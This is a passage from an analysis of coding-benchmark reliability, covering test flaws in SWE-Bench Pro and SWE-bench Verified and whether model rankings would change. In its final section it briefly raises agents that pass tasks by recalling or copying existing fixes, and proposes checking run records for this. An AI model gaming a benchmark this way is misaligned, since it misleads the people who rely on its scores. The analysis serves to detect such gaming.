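A model may do better on these tasks because it is better at guessing details that the instructions omit, or because it memorized the original fix during training. Following instructions more literally would lower a model's score on the Open Library task, where the instructions specify one space but the tests require two. Datacurve found that GPT-5.5 was the least likely of the models it tested to miss a stated requirement. If GPT-5.4 was similar, misleading prompts may have lowered its score more than its rivals' scores.

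Results from SWE-bench Verified show that strict tests can lower some scores more than others. When Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict tests in that benchmark, 61% of the failed patches they regraded passed. Each of the 30 best submissions would have gained between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500. Some of that spread may exist because weaker submissions had more failures to correct, but a difference of six tasks would be enough to reverse the order of GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro.

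Correcting tests that are too lenient can also change the rankings. Aggarwal and Hu cite an earlier study, SWE-ABS, in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified and changed the rank of all of the top 30 submissions.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing faulty tasks can raise some models' scores and lower others', even if the average rises. Removing them also doesn't necessarily make small score differences meaningful. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared 29 pairs of neighbouring entries near the top of SWE-bench Verified, task by task, and found no reliable difference within any pair.

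### Evidence that would show whether the order changed

The easiest check would be to recalculate the scores on Pro-618 from each April model's list of passed and failed tasks, which would need no new runs. GPT-5.4 would overtake GLM-5.1 if GLM-5.1 had passed at least six more of the 113 removed tasks than GPT-5.4 had.

However, removing tasks also discards correct solutions. If the tests wrongly rejected more correct solutions from GPT-5.4 than from the other models, it would get credit for them only if someone graded them again. V2's repaired grading program could regrade the patches from the April runs for tasks whose instructions haven't changed. The models would need to attempt the other tasks again, because they might have written different code if they had known the missing requirement.

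The best test would therefore be a new run of all four models on V2 under one setup, with no access to existing fixes and several attempts at every task. Dan and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 once in each of two harnesses. It solved 36 tasks in only one of them, 15 in mini-swe-agent and 21 in the other. That net difference of six tasks for a single model is larger than GLM-5.1's April lead.

A model could still solve a V2 task by remembering the fix from training, since the original fixes were public before the models came out. Scale AI's 276 private tasks would help with this if someone checked them for the same faults. Records of the original runs would show whether any agent had copied an existing fix.
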